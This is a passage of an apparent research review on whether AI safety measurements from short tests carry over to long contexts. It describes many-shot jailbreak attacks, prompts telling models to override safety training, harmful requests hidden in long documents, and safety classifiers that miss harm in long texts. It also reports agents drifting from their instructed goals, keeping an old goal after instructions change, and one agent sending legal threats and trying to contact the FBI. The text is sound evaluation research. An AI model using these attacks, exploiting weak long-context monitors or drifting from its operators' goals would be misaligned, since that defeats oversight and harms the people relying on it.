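Existing fits do not settle which curve is better. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average normalised errors were similar, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences were not statistically significant. They then tested extrapolation on small models trained on artificial data, fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law, although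 all three had fitted the whole curve about equally well. A good fit to the available data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well, and the results from these small models may not hold for large ones.

Bigelow and colleagues gave models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers and also shifted the models' activations towards or away from the behaviour. They report a correlation of 0.98 between their predictions and measurements held out from the fit. The held-out measurements differed from the fitted ones in the strength of this shift, so the result supports the S-shaped curve but doesn't show that the first 16 examples can predict what happens at 128. Shifting the activations also moved the point at which the behaviour switched, so a small change in a model's initial tendency could have a large effect near that point.

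The Bayesian results broadly agree with Anil and colleagues about safety training. Arora and colleagues found that instruction training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model still behaved unsafely after enough examples. In their small models, light training mainly changed the prior, while heavier training could also suppress learning from unwanted examples. Larger models needed more training to get this second effect. The amount of training developers used, as well as the kind, may therefore explain why α did not change.

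### Whether the cause is length or content

In all these formulas, the rise comes from what the examples contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, that context length is the main cause. They gave Llama and Qwen models 50 harmful requests after contexts of up to about 128,000 tokens, and counted how many answers a judge model classified as harmful.

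To separate length from the number of examples, they used three sets of harmful examples, with averages of about 1,000, 250 and 60 tokens per example. It took 128, 512 and 2,048 examples respectively to fill the context. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Length of each example | 8,000 tokens in all | 64,000 tokens in all | 128,000 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 6% | 3% | 88% |
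| About 250 tokens | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| About 60 tokens | 68% | 31% | 80% |

At the full length, 16 times as many examples made little difference, which supports their conclusion. At 8,000 tokens, the set with the most examples had a far higher rate, so length alone can't explain those results. The sets also contained different examples, which may account for some of the gap.

Only two of the six models in the main comparison, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed the jump at full length. Two smaller Llama models gave no harmful answers at that length, and the largest Qwen model gave very few.

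Kim and colleagues also changed the content while keeping the length at about 128,000 tokens. Without added context, the rates were about 3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Content of the context | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 85% | 87% |
| Harmful and harmless examples | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless examples | 33% | 71% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% |
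| Meaningless continuous text | 95% | 18% |

Harmless text could clearly raise the rate, which learning from harmful examples doesn't explain. At a fixed length, the rate ranged from 15% to 95% in one model and from 10% to 87% in the other, depending on the content. The rate also didn't always rise with length. With essays as the added text, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B peaked at 91% at 8,000 tokens and fell to 15% at 128,000.

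These comparisons leave other explanations open because every context began with an instruction meant to override the model's safety training. Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction, but only with harmful examples. Under that instruction, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4% at half the full length to 78% at the full length, so the jump does not depend on the hostile instruction. The experiment does not show what effect harmless text has without the hostile instruction.

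The longest contexts were also close to the maximum these models accept, where models often work poorly. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of the context window for this reason. Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a much larger window, and the model's rate rose only from 21% at 64,000 tokens to 31% at 128,000. This suggests that nearness to the limit may matter more than the number of tokens, but the evidence comes from a single model that was also trained differently.

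Anil and colleagues measured log-probabilities, which can register very small probabilities, whereas Kim and colleagues measured common outcomes. If none of 50 requests produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The models also gave only their most likely answer each time, which misses rarer harmful answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-probability of harmful answers rose steadily with more examples while the measured rate stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on log-probabilities, which also tend to improve with length for ordinary text. But the same pattern would appear if harmful answers were becoming more likely but still too rare to show up in 50 requests. Their results therefore don't rule out a power law at low probabilities.

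### Filled contexts and ordinary runs

These experiments show that a rare output can become common along a fairly regular curve as examples of it accumulate in the context. Ordinary long runs don't contain hundreds of such examples, so we can't use their token counts to predict their behaviour from these curves. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens of harmless code in its context matches the longest experiments in length, but its context contains no examples of the rare output (*n* = 0).

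If only harmful actions count as examples, *n* stays at zero until the first one, so the curve does not give the per-step hazard, but it is relevant to what happens after that first action. In the Bayesian curve above, a single example raises the probability about sevenfold, from 0.0006% to 0.0045%, so a second harmful action would be more likely after the first but still unlikely.

The first action could also become more likely if milder acts, such as ignoring small instructions, count as partial examples, or if the agent reads a file that records other agents behaving badly. Anil and colleagues suggest that an agent's behaviour might drift this way without an attacker, but they did not test it.

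The fitted values are also specific to the models tested, and all the models in these four studies date from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues note that Meta had already reported training Llama 3.1 to resist long series of harmful examples. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the 8B model with instruction training was less affected by harmful examples than the version without it, but more affected by harmless ones. To learn how a newer model behaves, a developer would have to measure the curve again, using harmless text of the same length as a comparison.

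## Experiments that pad the context with unrelated text

Padding a prompt with harmless text tests whether length affects behaviour when nothing in the context encourages harm. Kim and colleagues found that even random text could weaken refusals, but their prompts also told the models to set aside their safety training. Other researchers have padded the context without such an instruction and measured common outcomes, mainly how often a model refuses a harmful request.

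### An agent benchmark with padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The tasks fall into eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and each takes several tool calls. In a typical task, the agent is told to make a fake video of two invented politicians and post it on X as real. The tools are simulated, so nothing is actually posted.

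AgentHarm's public test set has 44 tasks, each in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. The models could complete these tasks without padding, so any loss of performance would probably come from the padding. The researchers ran each task at least three times and also tested the models on harmless tasks.

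The experiments use two main measures. The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed. The refusal rate is the share of runs that a judge model classifies as refusals. A run can count as a refusal and still have a harm score above 0, because the agent gets credit for the steps it finished before refusing.

The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came in four kinds:

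- random tokens
- passages of fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on the general subject of the task
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them.

The unrelated text came either before the task description or after it. Hadeliya and colleagues compare the first arrangement to a context filled by earlier interactions. The second is closer to a long run on a single task in where it places the request, which stays near the start while the agent's work piles up after it. Neither arrangement contains code or tool output, which fill much of a real agent's context, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

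### Results for the four models

The main experiment used random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
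| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Changed little, then jumped near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast come from a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text gives the rate at that length as "half as high" as the original 80%, which would be 40%. At least one must be wrong. The odds of Grok not refusing rose sixfold if the rate fell to 40%, and 36-fold if it fell to 10%.

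GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose as the context grew to 200,000 tokens but had fallen by 800,000, although its performance had declined further. Extrapolating from tests of up to 200,000 tokens would have wrongly predicted more refusals at 800,000.

DeepSeek-V3.1's harm scores rose between zero and 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because refusals fell slightly. The scores returned to about their original level near the limit. Hadeliya and colleagues report the ten-point loss on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's stated window, so it isn't clear at what length the loss occurred.

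GPT-5 refused so many harmful tasks at every length that its harm scores had little room to fall. Hadeliya and colleagues also measured its refusal rate with a stronger judge and a stricter prompt than they used for the other models, because the usual judge missed refusals in which GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative.

The kind of padding and its position also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano had the highest harm scores when the padding was fiction, followed by relevant text, random tokens and other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this order keeps the instructions close to where the model acts on them, which is more like the text it saw in training. Length alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of a 100,000-token context, even when all the added text is harmless.

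### Refusal and inability

An agent's harm score can fall because the agent is less willing to do harm or because it is less capable overall. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original value at 200,000 tokens. Over the same range, the share of runs without a refusal fell from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and performance on harmless tasks fell by half. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5 gives about 0.32, close to the observed third. This calculation is rough because refused runs can earn partial credit, but it suggests that lost ability accounted for more of the fall than the extra refusals did.

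A lower refusal rate is equally hard to interpret, because a model can refuse less often without completing more harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could not complete harmless tasks either. Its harm score had already dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals at long lengths. For example, a model that has lost track of its task might reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count this as a refusal. Measuring refusals on harmless tasks of the same length is one way to check. If those rise just as much, the new refusals probably come from failures to follow the task rather than from greater caution.

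The timing of a refusal also matters, because outside a simulation, an agent that refuses after making tool calls might already have gathered private information or sent a message. Refusals that came after at least one tool call were a small share of the total, but that share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

Work on harmless tasks gives an idea of how much ability models can lose. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) kept the instructions for 15 office tasks fixed and increased the amount of material, such as emails and spreadsheets, that the agent had to search. They made 75 test cases at each length. The success rates of four of their seven models were as follows.

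| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

If an agent attempted every harmful task it received and its ability declined as Claude-4.5-Opus's did, the share it completed would fall from 96% to 15% with no change in its willingness. Plain padding should have a smaller effect, because an agent can ignore padding but has to search the material in LOCA-bench. LOCA-bench's software also cut off the earliest text when a context exceeded the model's window, which made the longest tasks even harder.

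This kind of protection may not last. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-Medium's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when Zeng and colleagues let it call its tools by writing code. A harmful agent would presumably benefit from the same change. Lost ability can also cause harm directly. In one LOCA-bench run, the agent changed the column names in a file despite an explicit instruction not to. If it had overlooked an instruction never to delete files, that would have been a safety failure.

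### Harmful requests inside long documents

Chat models are easier to test than agents because they only need to write one answer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) mainly study harmful requests split into fragments, but their control condition leaves each request whole. They inserted each of 100 harmful requests separately at a random point in book text, then asked the model in neutral wording to describe the complete procedure. They tested the same requests with no book text, 16,000 tokens of it and 64,000 tokens.

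An answer counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the maximum score of 5 for fulfilling the request. The average share of safe answers across 15 models fell from 100% to 96% and then 95%, with large differences between models.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 89% | 91% |
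| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without added text, all 15 models had perfect scores, so a short test could not have ranked them. By the 3/*n* rule, it could only have shown that each model's rate of unsafe answers was probably below 3%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate at 64,000 tokens was 45%, which is 15 times that limit, so its short-context rate clearly didn't transfer. Six of the models still gave no unsafe answers at 64,000 tokens. Their results are compatible with transfer, but the test was too small to rule out changes within rates below about 3%. The smaller falls in score are less certain, since three or four unsafe answers in 100 could easily be due to chance.

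A model that fails to find a request or can't answer it well will look safer. Inability therefore cannot explain Gemini-3-Flash's result, and an increase in harm at longer lengths is more informative than a decrease. Inability could explain some of the good results, however. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests in the same format, its accuracy fell from 95% with no added text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its safe rate on harmful requests at that length was 99%. If it also missed a quarter of the harmful requests, then about 25 of every 99 safe results are not evidence of whether it would refuse.

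The comparison with ordinary use is limited because the harmful request was inside a document and the user's own question was neutral. As the document grows, the model may become less likely to detect the request, which would not happen if the user made it directly at the end of the prompt.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with and without contexts of a few thousand words. Models that did well without the context did not necessarily do well with it, so here too a ranking from short tests was unreliable. The paper also compared random, irrelevant and relevant context on 400 requests and varied the length on 200. Relevant text and longer inputs could each make answers less safe. So some of the harm from a long document may come from its subject, which a test with random padding would miss.

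Training may explain part of the difference between models. In a separate paper also called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that combining safety training on short texts with ordinary training on long ones was not enough to make models safe at long lengths. Training on safety examples with long contexts improved behaviour at both short and long lengths. A model trained on such examples may therefore respond to padding quite differently from the models in these tests.

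### Judges that miss more in long texts

The measured rate can also change because of the judge. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately. Safety classifiers are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, and companies use them to screen prompts and answers. The researchers placed short unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length. On average, the classifiers detected 76% of the unsafe passages in texts of about 250 words but only 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. They recognised safe texts about equally well at both lengths.

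Chen and colleagues also filled the longer texts with copies of the unsafe passage, to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the unsafe passage making up a smaller share of the text. The rest came from length itself or from limits on what the classifiers could read. When the neutral text was code, which is closer to an agent's record, average detection across six classifiers fell from 84% to 49%.

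A judge with this weakness would make long runs look safer than they are. The figures below use the two average detection rates and assume the judge never raises a false alarm.

| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful cases the judge detects | 76% | 25% |
| Measured rate if the true rate is 1% at both lengths | 0.76% | 0.25% |
| Measured rate if the true rate rises from 1% to 3% | 0.76% | 0.75% |

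If a judge's detection rate in long runs is a third of its rate in short runs, the measured failure rate would fall to a third when the true rate stayed the same, and would not change when the true rate tripled. A tester can correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the judge's detection rate, but only after measuring the detection rate at each length with known harmful examples that are about as hard to notice as real failures.

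In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found a similar problem with general-purpose models. They gave three open models with seven or eight billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. Most of the lists had 600 to 6,000 tokens, and two of the models also received lists of up to 30,000. As the researchers added harmless sentences, the models missed more of the harmful ones. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences were near the beginning, and found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

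The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones. Such a model, used as a judge, could report a plausible rate while flagging many of the wrong sentences. This would be especially misleading for rare outputs, because the tester needs to find the few failures. Harmful sentences made up at least 1% of the text in these lists, but one harmful command could be a far smaller part of a long run.

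The padding experiments mostly avoid this problem. Hadeliya and colleagues hid the padding from their judges, and Fu and colleagues' judge compared the model's answer with the original request. But a judge of a real run can't skip the earlier text, because it may need that text to decide whether an action was allowed.

Classifiers detect harmful passages in long texts much better when they judge short pieces of the text separately. Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers, using a score that penalises both missed harmful passages and false alarms. The average score fell from 82.7 on the shortest texts to 40.2 on the longest. When they split the texts into pieces and adjusted the size of the pieces to the length of the text, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4.

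Judging a text piece by piece has two drawbacks for rare events. First, more pieces mean more chances of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one piece in 1,000, a 32,000-word text split into 64 pieces has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 620 of 10,000 harmless runs would be flagged. Second, the method can miss harm that is only apparent when several pieces are read together, such as when one piece prohibits a command and another contains it.

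### What a test with 44 tasks can detect

Each of the 44 tasks accounts for 2.3 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, or from about two tasks to 17 or 18. It is much less useful for the differences Hadeliya and colleagues describe between categories of harm, because each category has only five or six tasks on average.

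If none of the 44 tasks led to a harmful action, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions would be 6.6%. Running each task three times gives 132 runs and an upper bound of about 2.3% for the average rate on those 44 tasks. For harmful tasks in general, the bound stays closer to 6.6%, because repeating a task provides little information about other tasks. If the judge detected only a quarter of harmful actions, no detections in 44 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

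The other tests have somewhat better resolution but are still far from measuring rare outputs.

| Study | Requests at each length | Upper bound if no output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hadeliya and colleagues | 44 | 6.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 100 | 3.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, test of length | 200 | 1.5% |

Such tests would probably miss even a very large change in the probability of a rare output. If padding raised the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in 1,000, a test with 44 tasks would still have about a 96% chance of finding no harmful actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 23,000 independent runs at each length. With 200,000 tokens of padding per run, the longer condition alone would require about 4.7 billion tokens.

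Padding's effect on common outcomes doesn't establish its effect on rare ones. A sixfold increase in Grok 4 Fast's odds of not refusing doesn't imply a sixfold increase in the odds of an action it almost never takes. Padding might affect the two outcomes through different mechanisms, or in opposite directions.

Padding has one advantage for measuring rare outputs, because a longer fixed input doesn't by itself make importance sampling less efficient. A tester could put 100,000 tokens of padding before a harmful request and estimate the probability of a harmful answer with and without the padding. Because the padding comes first, the software can process it once and reuse the result for every request and sampled answer. None of these padding studies estimated probabilities this way.

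## Experiments on long simulated agent runs

In a real run, most of the context consists of the agent's own commands, their results and what it has written about them. Researchers can study such context in simulations, where they can repeat a run with different random events and change its length or history. So far they have mostly counted common outcomes, such as an agent losing track of a goal, making arithmetic mistakes or letting a small business fail.

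### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions during a run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having agents manage the portfolio of an invented firm, Apex Capital. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Each step was one three-month quarter of trading, in which the agent received new prices and used most of its tools at least once.

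In the pressure experiment, agents worked for 30 steps while receiving news articles and emails in favour of the opposite goal, but no orders to change. In the goal-switching experiment, the researchers instructed the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached a target and then return to its main goal of minimising emissions. The first phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens on average, and the researchers scored the ten steps after it. They also ran a version that combined goal switching with pressure.

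They scored drift through action by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or change of goal. An agent that put 90% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 65% in the test scored 0.25. Drift through inaction was the share of the final portfolio made up of wrong stocks that the agent had failed to sell after the switch, again compared with the baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that did better than its baseline scored 0.

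When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Their action scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its one and only goal removed most of the drift. Goal switching caused drift even with this stronger wording, and the drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

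Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through action in 240 goal-switching runs. Its inaction score was notable in only one condition, averaging 0.72 after 64 steps with added pressure, so it was investing new money correctly but keeping most of the stocks it should have sold. The paper's abstract describes the model's adherence as nearly perfect for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, which fits the action scores but not this inaction score.

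Action drift occurred in none of the 240 runs, so the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1.2%. That bound pools all the lengths and both versions of the experiment. Each combination of length and version had only 20 runs, so the bound for the longest runs alone is 14%.

### Why the drift grew

Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find out what was causing the drift. They first replaced the whole first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose very little with length, except for the inaction scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Distance from the original instructions was therefore not enough to explain the drift. (A repeated token is an extreme kind of padding, though, and other kinds can have different effects.)

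They also emptied the context at the end of the first phase but left the agent with the same portfolio. The drift no longer grew with the number of steps, so overly complicated portfolios weren't the cause. Together, the two tests suggest that the drift came from the content of the history, a long series of examples of the agent pursuing the other goal.

In a third test, the researchers looked for this kind of pattern-matching directly by keeping the user's messages but replacing everything the agent had done with random strings. An agent that continued the pattern would write more nonsense instead of trading, and would get the highest drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the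 evidence only suggestive. An agent that stops using its tools also fails differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

In the last test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued histories that the other had produced. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own histories, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more. This might be because Sonnet's written reasoning contained reminders of the main goal. These changes were usually not significant, and a large gap in drift between the two models remained.

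### Drift inherited from another agent

By 2026, this test had become too easy for newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models or variants by giving them the goal of maximising profits while pressuring them towards low emissions. All seven stayed at or very close to zero drift for 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

Menon and colleagues used a different score, which depends on what the agent holds at that moment:

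drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of its portfolio in the wrong stocks, so a portfolio with 30% in the wrong stocks scores 0.3. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects its holdings, which makes it useful for studying recovery, but it isn't directly comparable with the scores in the original study.

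The newer models did much worse when they had to continue another model's run. Menon and colleagues had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before answering resisted drift better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal but failed to restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

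They also tried goal switching with a first phase of 16 or 32 steps. GPT-4o mini completed this phase and ten further steps before a newer model took over. After the shorter history, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After the longer history, only GPT-5.1 did, and most models had higher drift scores than after the shorter one. The other models usually put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done. The longer history contained both more tokens and more examples of the earlier goal, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

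A model can also continue its past behaviour after its instructions change. In another experiment, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

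Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio, though a model's preferences between the goals might also matter.

Newer models therefore still drift in some conditions, although the newest in this study date from 2025. The estimates are also rough. A failure that never appeared in the trading simulation, with ten runs per condition, could still have a rate of up to 26%, and one that never appeared in the five emergency room runs could have a rate of up to 45%. The pressure test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so more runs would not have shown how the models respond to other transcripts.

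### Errors that lead to more errors

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes after its context has filled with its earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one of the words, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

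A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, and one with 99.9% would have the same chance of completing 693. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of answering every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns, because its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

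To separate self-conditioning from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A hypothetical model might be right 98% of the time at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a history with no mistakes, and 60% at turn 100 after a history in which half the answers are wrong. Length would explain the fall from 98% to 90%, and the mistakes would explain the further fall to 60%, because the two histories are equally long.

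Both effects appeared in the real results. Larger models were less affected by length, and three very large ones, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But they became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A test with a clean history of 100 turns would not have shown this weakness.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the models' training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the context. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this works only for tasks in which the agent doesn't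 need the earlier turns.

The evidence is much weaker for agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They warn that it is hard to tell which steps were correct in such tasks. Nobody rewrote the histories to test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, so an agent that repeats a mistake may just be unable to do that part of the task.

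The main experiments used 100 runs for each of the smaller models and 20 to 50 for the largest. If an error never appears at a given turn, the upper bound on its rate there is therefore about 3% for the smaller models and 6–14% for the largest. The experiments measured accuracy, and no one has shown that a history of wrong sums makes a harmful action more likely. If an agent's own harmful actions made further ones more likely, that effect could begin only after the first harmful action, as with harmful examples in a filled context.

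### Failures after the context has stopped growing

A run can become very long while its context stays the same size. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens. But the software gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each call, so most of those 25 million tokens were probably the same recent text processed repeatedly. The agent could save older information in notes and databases.

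Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Failures often began when an agent received an email with an expected delivery date and tried to stock the machine before the goods arrived. The agent then went off on a tangent and usually didn't recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived.

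Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory became full.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
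| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory was full, some of them weeks later. Context growth can't explain these failures, because the context had already stopped growing when they began. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.167 between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped, but without Gemini 2.0 Pro the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that sends fewer messages per simulated day will tend to reach both events on a later day.

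Filling the memory could still contribute in another way, because the software then drops an old message whenever a new one arrives. The three older Gemini models in the table stopped selling an average of two to six days after this began. However, in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a 60,000-token memory did worse than agents with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, which suggests that simple forgetting is not the cause. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that hiding older turns helped.

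Each model or memory size had only five runs, so a kind of failure that never appeared could still occur in up to 45% of runs. The attempt to contact the FBI occurred in one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, so its true rate could be between about 0.5% and 72%.

### Whether short tests predict long runs

Short tests can help rank models by how well they will do on longer tasks, but several in these experiments missed failures that appeared in longer runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no notable drift through inaction after 32 steps but a great deal after 64. In the running-total task, even models that were nearly perfect over 100 turns became less accurate when Sinha and colleagues ran it for longer.

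How a test divides work across turns also affects the result. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed but varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with a moderate number of moderately difficult turns. A test with the same total work as a long run but fewer turns could therefore give a misleading result.

A short test can also fail to predict drift because it measures a different behaviour. Menon and colleagues tested whether models would follow the system's instructions when a user's message directly contradicted them, and the results did not consistently match the models' resistance to drift. The two GPT-5 models followed the system's goal in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B came next, although it often inherited drift, while the Gemini models usually followed the user despite resisting drift better in several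 other tests.

The most encouraging result comes from Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They designed simple tests of abilities that long tasks might depend on, such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one test of about ten steps correlated strongly with scores on many tests of hundreds of steps. An adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, a benchmark where agents fix bugs in real software, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The predicted SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

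These correlations are between the scores of different models, so they are evidence that a ranking can transfer from short tasks to longer ones. More capable models tend to do better on most tests, which may account for part of the agreement. The abstract doesn't give the number of runs, so the smallest detectable rate can't be calculated from it. A correlation between success rates also gives no upper limit on how often an agent does something harmful.

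Tests on SWE-bench also extend the prediction to more steps, but not necessarily to long contexts. Raju and colleagues recorded the short bug-fixing runs on a checked version of this benchmark, and the runs stayed short even though the software kept every step in the context. Agents solve these tasks through a series of small actions, such as opening one file or running one test, and never need to read the whole program at once.

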